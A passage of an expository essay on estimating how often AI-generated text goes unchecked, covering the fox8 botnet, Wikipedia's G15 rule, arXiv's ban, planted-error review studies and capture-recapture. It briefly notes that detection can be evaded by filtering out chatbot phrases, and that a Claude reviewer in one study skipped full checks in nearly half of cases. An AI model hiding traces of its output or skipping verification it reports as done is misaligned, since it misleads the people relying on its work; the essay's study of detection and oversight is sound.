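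Most of these accounts were false positives. Yang and Menczer examined 100 of them by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. The other 24 were probably bots, which are accounts run at least partly by software. Some of the suspected bots kept linking to the same three websites, one of which was fox8.news. The researchers found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites and named the group fox8.

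Ordinary people might also link to the same website, so Yang and Menczer looked for other signs that the accounts belonged together. Each account followed about 13 others in the group, a number that varied much less than it does among real users. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two of the other accounts that had posted the phrase. Many displayed selfies copied from elsewhere on the internet. The three websites also appeared to have a common owner, since they were registered within two days of each other in February 2023 and shared an IP address. They copied their articles from established media and prompted visitors to install suspicious software.

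Together, these findings are strong evidence that a single operator ran the accounts, although Yang and Menczer could not be sure that ChatGPT wrote everything the accounts posted. The study also probably left many bots unexamined. If 24% of all 9,112 accounts were bots, there would be about 2,200, nearly twice as many as in fox8. This estimate is rough because the 24% comes from a sample of 100 accounts.

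The fox8 accounts' recent posts included 1,205 that revealed a chatbot had written them. In 81% of these, the chatbot had refused to write something harmful or hateful, and in 12% the operator had asked for something it could not do, such as browsing Twitter. Yang and Menczer warn against concluding that most of the operator's requests were malicious, because a malicious request is more likely to produce a refusal. Similarly, Amazon sellers who asked for trademarked names are probably overrepresented among those whose listings contained refusals.

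These posts also allow a rough estimate of the leak rate. The accounts had posted an average of about 150 times each, or some 170,000 times in total, so about one post in 140 revealed the chatbot. If nobody read the posts before they went out, the catch rate was zero, and the leak rate equals the rate at which the chatbot produced such messages. But the estimate is too high for bots in general, because the study included only accounts that had posted the phrase at least once.

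### How detection software performed

Yang and Menczer tested three programs on the fox8 accounts, including Botometer and GPTZero's detector. Botometer, which scores Twitter accounts on more than 1,000 features of their behaviour, recognised almost none of the accounts as bots. GPTZero's detector put the probability that the text was AI-generated close to zero for nearly all their posts, even those in which the chatbot identified itself.

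OpenAI's detector did better. The researchers averaged its scores for each account's posts and tried to use those averages to separate the 1,140 bots from 1,140 human accounts whose posts dated from years before ChatGPT. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. With the best cutoff, the method achieved an F1 score of 0.84 out of 1. F1 combines the share of bots that the method found with the share of flagged accounts that were bots.

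The method then failed on ordinary Twitter users. It flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts (41%), but when the researchers checked the 250 with the highest scores, only a few looked suspicious. Very short posts caused many of the errors. The detector gave both "thank you" and "amen" more than 60 points, for example. Bots made up half the accounts in the first test, but bots of this kind were probably rare on Twitter, so even a moderate error rate among humans produced far more false alarms than correct detections.

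In 2023, Yang and Menczer searched for a careless phrase, followed the links, and found fox8, a botnet that detection software could not identify. Detectors have improved since then, as the tests on peer reviews show. Yang and Menczer called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", because other operators might be more careful. An operator could remove the phrases with a basic keyword filter, without anyone reading the posts.

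### NewsGuard's count of automated news sites

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, began looking for AI-written sites in much the same way. In April 2023, its analyst McKenzie Sadeghi and a colleague noticed many Twitter posts containing ChatGPT error messages and started searching for the same phrases elsewhere. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that they searched for typical chatbot phrases in several search engines and a media monitoring service, then used text classification software to confirm that a site was mostly or entirely AI-written. They found 49 such sites in seven languages that month.

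Sadeghi told the Post that many of these sites operate "with little to no human oversight", so error messages go online before anyone sees them.

By March 2026 NewsGuard (2026) had counted 3,006 sites, but it now finds them with Pangram's detector rather than relying on error messages, and analysts review the results to remove false positives. To qualify, a site must publish a substantial amount of AI text, fail to disclose this clearly, and look to an average reader as though people wrote it. The later method can find sites that never published an error message, so the two counts can't show how fast such sites multiplied.

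NewsGuard reports that its list more than doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. That rate must be recent, since even 300 sites a month would add 3,600 in a year, more than the entire list. NewsGuard sells the list to advertisers who want to avoid the sites, so it has a commercial interest in a longer list.

None of the three criteria concerns whether anyone reads the articles. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), the company's tracking page, still describes the sites as having little or no human oversight. That was a reasonable inference when every site on the list had published a chatbot's error message. It is weaker for a site that qualifies because a detector flagged its style as AI-generated, since someone may have edited those articles.

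### Absent review and failed review

A trace in a bulk seller's catalogue or a botnet's posts usually means that review was absent. Nobody had the job of reading the text before it went out, so calling the trace a reviewer's carelessness would be misleading. Review fails when somebody has that job and either skips it or misses the trace. When traces in these catalogues and botnet posts become more numerous, it is probably because more people have automated their publishing or because the software refuses requests more often.

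*Dawn*, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, provided a clear example of failed review on 12 November 2025. It printed a business report on October's car sales that ended with a chatbot's offer to write "an even snappier 'front-page style' version", as quoted in KGTV's *Fact or Fiction*. Readers mocked the paper on social media.

*Dawn* removed the offer from the online version of *Auto sales rev up in October* (2025) and added an editor's note below the article. The editor admitted that someone had used AI to edit the report, against the paper's policy, and that the report had contained "AI-generated artefact text". The editor expressed regret and announced an investigation. The paper printed a similar notice, *Regret* (2025), the next day.

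Dawn's *AI Policy*, which dated from January of that year, bans the use of AI to write or edit news stories and promises "careful human review" of every piece of AI-assisted content. Neither rule kept the chatbot's output out of the paper. The notices do not identify who used the chatbot or who was supposed to read the page. The person who edited the report may not have told anyone about the AI. In that case, the colleagues who handled it afterwards would have had no reason to apply the review rule, though ordinary proofreading should still have caught the sentence.

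Other edited publications have made the same mistake. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, lists a *Telegraph* article from May 2026 that contained a chatbot's introduction to "two additional subheads". In July, *Marie Claire Australia* published a chatbot's comment that a new phrase "lands more naturally" than the old one. Its publisher said the reporter had used AI in line with company policy, which may be true but doesn't explain why the chatbot's comment to the reporter was published as part of the article.

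Readers can't always tell whether nobody reviewed a text or a reviewer missed the problem. In April 2026, the website Space Daily published an article that opened with a chatbot's statement, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." The next sentence was a plan to write the article with four or five links. This reads like a note that an AI agent writes between steps of a task, so software may have researched, written and published the article in one run.

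Futurism found that Space Daily's owner, Brown Brothers Media, had laid off dozens of writers across its sites and effectively replaced them with AI. The company told Futurism that human editors are now responsible for reviewing and approving articles before publication, and that it had introduced new editorial standards in May, a month after the article appeared. The sentence on the website doesn't show whether a review failed in April or no editor was responsible for reviewing articles then.

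## Rules that treat a trace as proof that nobody checked

Wikipedia's volunteers and arXiv's moderators also receive text of this kind, and they seldom know who was supposed to read it. But both have adopted rules that let them assume nobody checked a text if it contains certain traces, and then delete the page or ban its authors.

### Wikipedia's criterion G15

Wikipedia's editors usually discuss an article for about a week before deleting it. For clear violations they have a faster procedure called speedy deletion. One editor flags the page, and an administrator, a volunteer with extra powers, confirms that it meets a condition on a fixed list and deletes it. In August 2025 the English-language Wikipedia added a condition known as G15, for "LLM-generated pages without human review". (LLM stands for large language model.)

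An administrator can apply G15 to a page that has any of three signs:

- a chatbot's remark to its user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"
- a citation of a work that does not exist
- a citation of a real work on a completely unrelated subject, such as a paper about a beetle species in an article on computer science

Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies* explains that G15 covers a page if only a language model could plausibly have produced it and editors can assume nobody reasonably reviewed it. These are separate conclusions, but editors have to draw both from the same sign.

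Ilyas Lebleu, who wrote some of the policy's key wording, defended it in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*. Lebleu argued that anyone can generate an article in seconds, while a week of discussion takes up many volunteers' time, and that Wikipedia's tools "were made for a completely different scale". Lebleu also argued that if users leave a chatbot's remark in place, "we can safely assume that they haven't reviewed anything of what they copy-pasted". Earlier, broader proposals had failed because editors disagreed about how to deal with AI text, but a short list of objective signs was easier to agree on.

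The list does not include writing style. Wikipedia's editors have catalogued many features common in chatbot writing, including overuse of em dashes and the words "moreover" and "breathtaking", but under the policy quoted in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*, such features "should not, on their own, serve as the sole basis" for deletion. A high score from detection software is not enough either.

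The main danger of judging by style is false accusations. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites research in which experts recognised 90% of AI texts and mistook 3.3% of human texts for AI. An earlier version of the page concluded that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one editor falsely. That doesn't follow, because the number of false accusations also depends on how many of the pages came from a chatbot:

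share of tags that are wrong = (3.3% × human pages) / (3.3% × human pages + 90% × AI pages)

About one in 28 of the expert's AI tags is wrong if half the pages examined came from a chatbot, and one in four if only a tenth did. People who seldom use chatbots are only slightly better than chance at spotting AI text.

Wikipedia editors can put a warning banner on a page merely because they suspect it contains AI text. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, counted 11,882 of these banners from October 2024 to September 2026. Three editors had placed 70% of them, so one person's mistaken idea of how AI writes could affect thousands of pages. The researchers also surveyed students in Vermont, who thought that neutral, unemotional writing sounded like AI, while the Wikipedia editors were suspicious of enthusiasm. The researchers argue that people often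 react to writing that seems wrong for its setting. They did not test whether the banners were correct.

The banners also can't show how often administrators use G15 or how often they misapply it. Outsiders would struggle to measure the error rate, because only administrators can read deleted pages.

Of the three signs, the unrelated citation seems the most likely to mislead. The flaw in Wikipedia's editing software produced this sign without a chatbot when it put a paper about rat livers into a list of Disney films. An administrator would presumably notice that people had written the page if they looked at all of it, but not if they checked only for the sign.

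G15 probably misses far more unchecked text than it wrongly removes. Most of the flagged articles that Wiki Education examined cited real sources that did not support the text, so G15 would not normally apply to them. Lebleu called the policy a "band-aid" for the most obvious cases.

By October 2026 editors had renamed the criterion "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages", which drops the claim about human review. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that a separate guideline from March 2026 bans AI-generated text from new and existing articles, though editors may still accept a model's suggestions for refining their own writing. If AI text is forbidden whether or not anyone has read it, an administrator only has to establish where the text came from. That may be why the title changed. The change also makes the rule easier to defend when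 the sign is a chatbot's remark, because such a remark is nearly conclusive evidence that someone used a chatbot but slightly weaker evidence that nobody read the result.

### arXiv's one-year ban

On 14 May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for unchecked AI text in a series of posts on X. Dietterich (2026) cited arXiv's code of conduct, which makes each author fully responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Authors may still use AI, but if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, arXiv will ban them for a year. After that, according to Research Information, a "reputable peer-reviewed venue" must accept each of their papers before they can post it on arXiv.

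That second requirement may be the harsher one, and the announcement set no end date for it. CERN Courier (2026) describes arXiv as the main channel through which physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists circulate papers before peer review. An author who has to wait for peer review can no longer use arXiv this way.

Dietterich's examples of evidence that would count, as reproduced by 404 Media, were hallucinated references and comments left by the model. Such comments included an offer to change a 200-word summary and a note that "the data in this table is illustrative" and that the author should fill in the real numbers.

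One violation is enough for a ban, but a moderator has to verify the evidence first, and authors can appeal before the ban becomes final, according to TechSpot. In replies to the announcement, Dietterich said that an algorithm selects papers for closer scrutiny and acknowledged that it might be biased. If so, some groups of authors will be caught more often than other, equally careless groups. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, noted that arXiv announced the rule in a social media thread, not on a formal policy page.

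It is unclear how many authors arXiv has banned, but strict enforcement of the rule would lead to a great many bans. The audit by Zhao and colleagues implies that arXiv papers from August 2025 contained about 860,000 references. Papers in their arXiv collection average 30 references each, which suggests about 28,000 papers. The share of papers with a few unmatched references had risen by 3.6 percentage points, so roughly 1,000 papers in that month alone may have contained a fabricated reference.

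Research-integrity experts welcomed the penalty but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). "Unenforceable" seems too strong. When Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references from conference papers, 16 assistants took about a month to review those their software had flagged. At that pace, six or seven people could keep up with arXiv's submissions. However, arXiv would also need people to hear appeals, and its papers are less uniform than conference papers, so they would probably produce more false alarms.

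The large AI conferences mostly penalise the paper. ICLR can reject papers that contain fabricated references, while ICML's rejections in 2026 were for AI use in reviews. NeurIPS was more lenient about the fabricated references GPTZero found in its accepted papers. Its organisers told Fortune that such errors don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content, because an author may have asked a language model only to format a citation.

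A rejection is easier to justify than a ban. A conference can reject a paper because a nonexistent source is a serious defect, without judging the authors' habits. arXiv's ban needs a further argument because it also blocks the authors' next papers, which may have no defects.

### From one trace to general distrust

Dietterich made that argument by saying that evidence of unchecked output "means we can't trust anything in the paper". This is more reasonably read as a claim about trust in the authors than as a claim that everything else in the paper is false. Readers have to take a great deal on trust, such as whether an experiment took place and whether the authors copied the numbers correctly. They do so because they assume that the authors are careful, and a trace is evidence against that assumption. Requiring prior peer review fits this reading, since someone else then has to look at the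 paper before arXiv accepts it. But peer review is a weak substitute for trust in the authors, since most of the fabricated references that Zhao and colleagues traced from preprints survived into the journal versions.

How much a trace should lower our trust depends on how often careful authors also leave one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

odds of carelessness after the trace = odds before × (trace rate among careless authors / trace rate among careful authors)

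Suppose one team in five is careless (odds of 1 to 4) and 5% of careless teams' papers contain a trace. If 0.25% of careful teams' papers contain one, a trace is 20 times as likely in a careless team's paper, and the odds that a paper with a trace came from a careless team are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If 1% of careful teams' papers contain one, a trace is 5 times as likely in a careless team's paper, and the probability is 56%.

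The rates here are illustrative, but the real ones surely differ between traces. Hardly any careful author would leave a chatbot's remark in the first sentence of a paper, but more would miss one bad reference among 60.

Suppose five people write a paper about batteries. Four run the experiments and analyse the data. The fifth writes the introduction, asks a chatbot for a source, and pastes in a reference to an article that doesn't exist. The reference is good evidence that none of the five looked it up. It is very weak evidence about the measurements, which the other four made without the chatbot. But under arXiv's code, all five are responsible for the whole paper, so arXiv could ban them all.

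There is a case for banning every author. Moderators can't see who wrote which paragraph, and if arXiv banned only the person at fault, a team could blame its most junior member. Shared responsibility also gives each author a reason to ask where the others got their references, which nobody did when K&L Gates received another firm's outline in *Lacey v. State Farm*. But this argument is about making authors careful in future, and it gives no reason to doubt the measurements in the battery paper. The argument also becomes absurd for the largest physics collaborations, whose papers can have some 3,000 authors.

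A stray label is even weaker evidence. Suppose an author has ChatGPT correct the English in a paper, compares every sentence with the original, and then copies the final version along with the words "Regenerate response". This author checked the model's output and failed only to proofread the last paste. Dietterich's wording requires evidence that the authors did not check, so the label alone shouldn't be enough for a ban. By contrast, if the note about illustrative data appears below a table of results, it is direct evidence that the numbers are invented, however careful the authors usually are.

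An appeal could help separate such cases. Authors who read a real source and garbled the citation should be able to produce the source and point to the relevant passage. The education study in *PLOS ONE*, however, came under further doubt when its authors got a similar opportunity and supplied replacement references.

The number of bad references in a paper is becoming a weaker sign of whether anyone checked it. When chatbots invented a large fraction of their references, a paper with only one or two bad ones had probably received some checking. But Claude Opus 4.5 left only three in the survey paper it wrote by itself in early 2026. A paper with three bad references might now come from a careful team that made a few mistakes or from a person who read nothing, and readers may not be able to tell which from the reference list alone.

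Lebleu's version of the argument is stronger than Dietterich's, because one person often pastes in a new Wikipedia article all at once. If that person missed a remark addressed to them, they probably didn't read the rest. Applying G15 by mistake also does less damage, because someone else can write a better page on the same subject after the first is removed. Wikipedia's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* tells editors to use G15 only if the page isn't worth keeping, and otherwise to rewrite it or cut it down.

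Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content says that editors may remove a person's other contributions without reviewing each one if that person has a history of adding AI text. Anyone who wants to restore the text must first check that the sources are reliable and support it, and rewrite it where necessary. This reverses the usual burden of proof, and editors will sometimes remove good work. But the rule relies on a history of AI use, which is better evidence of a habit than one trace in one paper.

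### Removing the trace without checking the text

When a trace can lead to a ban, authors have a strong reason to remove it, which is usually much easier than checking the text. Glynn predicted that unscrupulous authors would remove the traces instead of checking. Suppose authors submit 1,000 papers containing AI text they have never read, and 50 of the papers include a chatbot's remark. After arXiv announces its penalty, authors search for the usual phrases and delete the remarks from 45 of those papers. The number of papers with visible traces falls by 90%, but all 1,000 are still unchecked. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to manipulate it.

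Wikipedia's editors advise against treating the signs of AI writing as the thing to fix, because "that could just make detection harder" while the serious faults remain. But their advice page is public, and a careless contributor can use it as a list of things to delete. As of October 2026, the most common signs in new AI text, apart from the unambiguous ones, included leftover formatting symbols, AI-written edit summaries and vague claims of a connection between subjects. None of these is enough for deletion under G15. It is hard to tell whether contributors have learned to avoid the punishable signs or newer chatbots produce fewer of them.

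Fabricated references take more effort to remove than phrases, because someone or something has to look them up. But authors can leave that to software too. Tay tested 100 references from academic search tools, such as Elicit and Consensus, and found that these tools almost never invent one. They retrieve real papers from a database and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They may still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. An author could therefore use such a tool, read none of the sources, and avoid a penalty from arXiv's moderators. Courts are already seeing a similar shift from invented cases to real ones that lawyers misdescribe.

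Still, a fabricated reference does harm whatever it reveals about the author. Readers waste time looking for the work, real researchers get credit for things they never wrote, and other authors copy the citation until Google Scholar lists it as though it existed. A program that catches the reference before publication prevents these harms even if the author learns nothing. Spelling checkers have similarly made spelling mistakes a much weaker sign of carelessness, but few people would give them up for that reason.

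This reply is convincing for references but less so for leftover chatbot phrases, which do little harm in themselves and can help editors find worse problems. If a program had automatically deleted the button label from the education study in *PLOS ONE*, the paper might still be in the literature. A journal that screens for these phrases would do better to have the program hold the paper until a person has examined it.

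Journals and conferences could also keep fabricated references somewhat useful as an indicator by recording how many their software finds in each submission before the authors correct them. That would work until authors started running the same software before submitting. Editors would then have to compare some of the cited sources with the text to find out whether the authors had read them.

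## From a count of traces to a rate of human checking

An editor who compares the cited sources with the text can see fairly directly whether the authors read them. Most of the evidence about unchecked AI text is less direct, because it consists of counts of traces left in the text. We can't convert a count into a rate of checking without knowing what else affected the count.

### The chain as a formula

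Multiplying the number of documents by a rate for each step from AI-assisted draft to discovered trace gives

traces found = documents × AI share × leak rate × survival rate × chance of discovery

We want to find the survival rate, which here covers everyone who handles the draft before publication. We often know the number of documents and have a rough estimate of the AI share. Experiments with chatbots sometimes give a rough idea of the leak rate, but we usually have no good estimate of the chance of discovery.

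Crotty's count in The Scholarly Kitchen can serve as an example. He found suspicious chatbot phrases in 0.00007% of articles. Suppose that the AI share was 13.5%, the minimum that Kobak and colleagues estimated for biomedical abstracts, and that he found every phrase that survived. Then

leak rate × survival rate = 0.0000007 / 0.135 ≈ 0.000005

This means about one AI-assisted article in 190,000 was published with such a phrase. Any pair of rates whose product is one in 190,000 fits the count equally well.

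| Leak rate | Survival rate if searchers found every phrase | Survival rate if they found one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.001% | 52% | Impossible |

Authors and journals removed 99.95% of the phrases if the leak rate was 1%, but missed about half if it was 0.001%, which is very poor for remarks that any attentive reader would notice. If four people read each article in turn and were equally good at catching the phrases, each would have caught 85% of those that reached them in the first case and about 16% in the second.

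One entry is impossible because a survival rate can't exceed 100%. The count therefore sets a minimum for the leak rate, about 0.0005% if searchers found everything, but no useful limit on how well people checked.

The AI share adds less uncertainty than the leak rate. The 13.5% is for abstracts from 2024, while most of Crotty's articles date from 2023, for which Gray's minimum estimate is 1.15%. Using Gray's figure would make every survival rate in the table about 12 times as high, but the leak rates in the table differ by a factor of 1,000, and nobody has measured the true one for scientific papers. The fox8 botnet's rate of about one post in 140 is a poor substitute, because its operator often asked for things the chatbot refused to write, and scientists who want an introduction seldom make such requests.

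The leak rate is better known for fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that chatbots supplied did not exist. They estimate that 0.27% of references in PubMed Central were fabricated in August 2025. Dividing 0.27% by the experimental rates gives between 0.3% and 1.4%, which should equal the share of all references that came from a chatbot multiplied by the survival rate. The survival rate would then be between 15% and 68% if chatbots supplied 2% of all references, but only 1.5% to 7% if they supplied 20%. Nobody knows how many references come from chatbots, so this count is also consistent with both good and bad checking.

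### Following one flaw through successive stages

The unknown terms cancel if researchers count the same traces before and after a stage of review:

survival rate = traces after the stage / traces before the stage

The AI share and leak rate affect both counts equally, so they cancel when one count is divided by the other. The chance of discovery should largely cancel too if the same software searches both versions. Zhao and colleagues used this design to estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references pass arXiv's moderation and 85.3% persist from a bioRxiv preprint to the journal. These figures come from different preprint servers, so their product, 67%, is not the share that gets through both stages in any actual group of papers.

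This design also tolerates some false positives. Suppose software flags 100 references in a set of preprints, of which 80 are fabricated and 20 are real but obscure. If journals remove 15 of the fabricated ones and none of the real ones, the apparent survival rate is 85% and the true one is 65/80, or 81%. That error is fairly small, whereas the count of 100 overstates the number of fabricated references by a quarter.

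The main limitation is that somebody must have kept the earlier version. Preprint servers keep what authors submitted, but the first draft usually stays on the author's computer. Researchers can therefore measure what journals remove, but not what authors remove before anyone else sees the text, when most of the checking ought to happen.

Organisations could record these stages themselves. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies do so for the research and engineering work their AI systems produce. For each output, a company would log whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, and what defects it had. The company would also log whether each defect was discovered during review, between review and production, or after production. If it found 80 defects during review and 20 later, its reviewers caught at most 80%, because some defects may still be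 undiscovered. The paper rates the feasibility of such records as low to moderate. One difficulty is that people and AI often write parts of the same output.

### The BMJ's planted errors

Another way to avoid the unknown terms is to put errors into a text deliberately. The experimenter then knows how many errors reached the reviewer and doesn't have to estimate how often they arise. Editors at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, did this long before ChatGPT, so their results provide a baseline for human review without AI.

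Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 reports they received mentioned an average of two of the eight. According to *The Peer Review Process*, a later review article, nobody found more than five. Neither hiding the authors' names from some reviewers nor requiring some to sign their reports made a significant difference.

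In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a larger experiment to test whether training would help. They took three published papers about randomised trials, removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After they had reviewed the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and a third got no training.

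On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. On the second, the home-study group found 3.14 and the training-day group 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. By the third paper, about six months after the training, the differences were no longer significant. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later summarised ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

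Richard Smith (2006), who edited the *BMJ* during the experiments, wrote in *Peer review* that no reviewer found all the errors, most found about a quarter, and some found none. He considered this strong evidence that peer review is poor at detecting errors.

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, raised an objection in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had reviewed the paper without knowing that it was part of an experiment. She told the editors that it had fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to look more closely if they wanted a fuller list, but they never asked for one. Greenhalgh was sure that many reviewers would have done the same, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject a paper. If she is right, the experiments measured how many errors reviewers reported, which may be far fewer than they noticed.

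Smith replied that Greenhalgh had no evidence about the other reviewers and that the journal had run similar studies more than once. Schroter and colleagues had acknowledged that some reviewers might stop after finding enough to condemn the paper.

The second experiment makes it doubtful that early stopping explains most of the missed errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. A reviewer who thinks a paper should be published has no reason to stop at three fatal flaws. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its randomisation was biased, compared with less than 40% of the others. At least 30% of reviewers did not recommend rejecting the first paper, although it had nine major errors.

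The experiments were also artificial in other ways. Schroter and colleagues told reviewers that the papers were part of a study and did not pay them. Some may have made less effort as a result, while others may have been more careful because someone was assessing them. A few discovered the original articles and either assumed that the papers were good or searched harder for the changes. In the 1998 experiment, however, one group did not know about the study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'.

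Only 48% of the reviewers whom Schroter and colleagues assessed took part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who continued (2.11 compared with 2.67). If the people who declined to take part resemble the dropouts, ordinary reviewers may catch even less than 29% of errors.

A journal normally uses more than one reviewer. If each independently catches 29% of the errors, two would catch about 49% and three about 64%. In practice they would catch fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, biased randomisation was the error reviewers reported most often.

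We can't compare these rates directly with the 85.3% survival rate for fabricated references, because reviewers need expertise to find a flaw in a trial's design. They could find a fabricated reference with a search, but few think that searching is their job. Still, the experiments are a reason not to blame AI for every failure of review, since reviewers missed most of the errors that the *BMJ* planted at a time when nobody could have delegated a review to a chatbot.

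### Planted errors and AI

Researchers now use planted errors to test AI reviewers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. These results look much better than the *BMJ* results, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak also did not count false positives, so a system that criticised everything would catch many planted errors and still be of little use to an editor.

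*Counting the Bandages* (2026) also measures how much checking an AI reviewer does. The reviewer, a Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, received short financial briefs that contained either no error or one wrong figure, such as a number from another company. It could use a tool to look up a company's accounts one line at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. The number of lookups distinguished a reviewer that checked and missed the error from one that didn't check.

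At an error rate of 5%, a full check would have taken 27 minutes and skipping it would have lost an expected 30, so the two options were nearly equal. The model checked every line in 54% of cases. According to the paper, this is not direct evidence about people. But a journal could collect similar evidence from human reviewers if they read papers on a website that recorded which references they opened.

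Planted errors can also test a whole organisation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as a backdoor in a program, in their AI agents' work and measure the share that neither the monitoring software nor the staff identify. That share is a survival rate for the whole system, including any work that the software never passes to a person. The result would still depend on whether the planted flaws resembled real ones, a question Litvak also leaves open for the psychology papers.

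### Estimating what two searches both missed

When texts are already published, planting errors doesn't help, but two people can search the same texts independently. We can then estimate how many traces both missed from how many of the same traces they found. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 80 fish they catch have marks, then about a quarter of all the fish have marks, so the lake contains about 400.

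In 1976, the mathematician George Pólya applied the same reasoning to proofreading. Suppose that one proofreader finds *a* errors, another finds *b*, and *c* of them are the same. If the first catches a fraction *p* of all *E* errors and the second independently catches a fraction *q*, then *a* is about *pE*, *b* is about *qE*, and *c* is about *pqE*. It follows that

total errors ≈ *a* × *b* / *c*

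errors both missed ≈ (*a* − *c*) × (*b* − *c*) / *c*

Plus Magazine gives an example in which two readers find 32 and 23 errors, with 16 in common. The text should contain 32 × 23 / 16 = 46 errors. Together the readers found 39, so about 7 remain. The overlap also gives each reader's catch rate. The first reader found 16 of the second's 23 errors, or 70%, and the second found 16 of the first's 32, or 50%.

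If the readers find no errors in common, the formula fails because it divides by zero. Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example* mentions a version that divides by *c* + 1 instead.

Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, proves that the estimate becomes reliable when there are many errors. If a text has *m* errors, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than a fraction *ε* of *m* is at most

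6 × exp(−2*ε*²*k*²*m*)

where *k* depends on the two catch rates and is never more than 1/8. This is a cautious guarantee. For 46 errors, the expression is greater than 1 even if we accept an error of nearly 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A standard approximation suggests that chance would typically move the estimate of 46 by only about four.

Klazar's proof assumes that the two readers work independently and that each has the same chance of catching every error. If some errors are much easier to find, both readers find the easy ones, the overlap is large, and the estimate is too low.

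For example, a text might have 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones. If two readers each catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, each finds 50 errors. On average they have 41 in common, so the formula gives 50 × 50 / 41, or about 61 errors in the text. Together they have found 59, so they would conclude that only two remain, when there are actually 41.

Litvak's results show how this could happen with real reviewers. The AI systems together caught 93 of the 100 planted errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If certain omissions are hard for every reviewer to notice, we can't tell how many there are from the overlap in what reviewers find.

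Programs that detect AI text have the same problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) combines the results of different detectors and tests whether they make mistakes independently. On two sets of texts involving AI, the detectors' misses had correlations of 0.27 and 0.18, so when one detector missed a text, the other was more likely to miss it too. According to the study, this makes its estimate of AI text too low. Misses by two detectors from the same company, Pangram, were more strongly correlated, at 0.43 and 0.56. The calculation includes only one of them because using both would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

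Nobody seems to have searched for traces in a way that fits the formula well. Glynn added papers from the Retraction Watch list to Academ-AI, so the overlap between the two collections can't show how many papers both missed. Glynn and Strzelecki both searched Google Scholar for typical ChatGPT phrases, so both would have missed any paper that was not in Google Scholar or whose only traces were unusual phrases.

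The two searches of NeurIPS papers come closer, but the second examined only papers in which GPTZero had already found something. Stringhini and Blackburn confirmed 107 hallucinated references, including 71 on GPTZero's list. If that list had 100 entries and authors had corrected 26, 74 were still present. The formula then gives a total of about 112 hallucinated references, so the two searches together would have missed only one or two. That may be roughly right for these 50 papers, but the estimate doesn't cover the thousands of other conference papers that nobody searched twice.

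The two large audits of references that Badalova and Mayr compare can't be combined this way either. Zhao and colleagues estimate an excess without identifying which references are fabricated, so they have no list to compare with the one from Topaz and colleagues.

A better test would be fairly easy to arrange. Two teams could check the references in the same random sample of papers, using different software and databases, without seeing each other's results. Both would still miss some references, such as those Google Scholar lists by mistake, so their estimate would probably be a minimum.

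### Copied misprints as evidence of reading

The best-known attempt to use errors in published text to infer how much people check also predates chatbots. In *Read before you cite!* (2003), Simkin and Roychowdhury, two engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to estimate from counts of misprints how many authors had read the papers they cited.

Simkin and Roychowdhury studied the roughly 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. In 196 of them, the volume, page number or year was wrong. But there were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. They concluded that most people who made these errors had copied the citation from another paper's reference list.

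Their simplest estimate assumes that the first author to make each misprint had read the original and that everyone who repeated it had not:

share of readers ≈ different misprints / all misprints = 45/196 ≈ 23%

However, an author may also introduce a new misprint while copying. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled the process. Each new author finds the citation in an earlier paper. With probability *R*, the author consults the original, and otherwise copies what the earlier paper has. In both cases, there is a small probability *M* of a new misprint. If *N* is the number of citations, *D* the number of different misprints and *T* the number of all misprints, the model predicts

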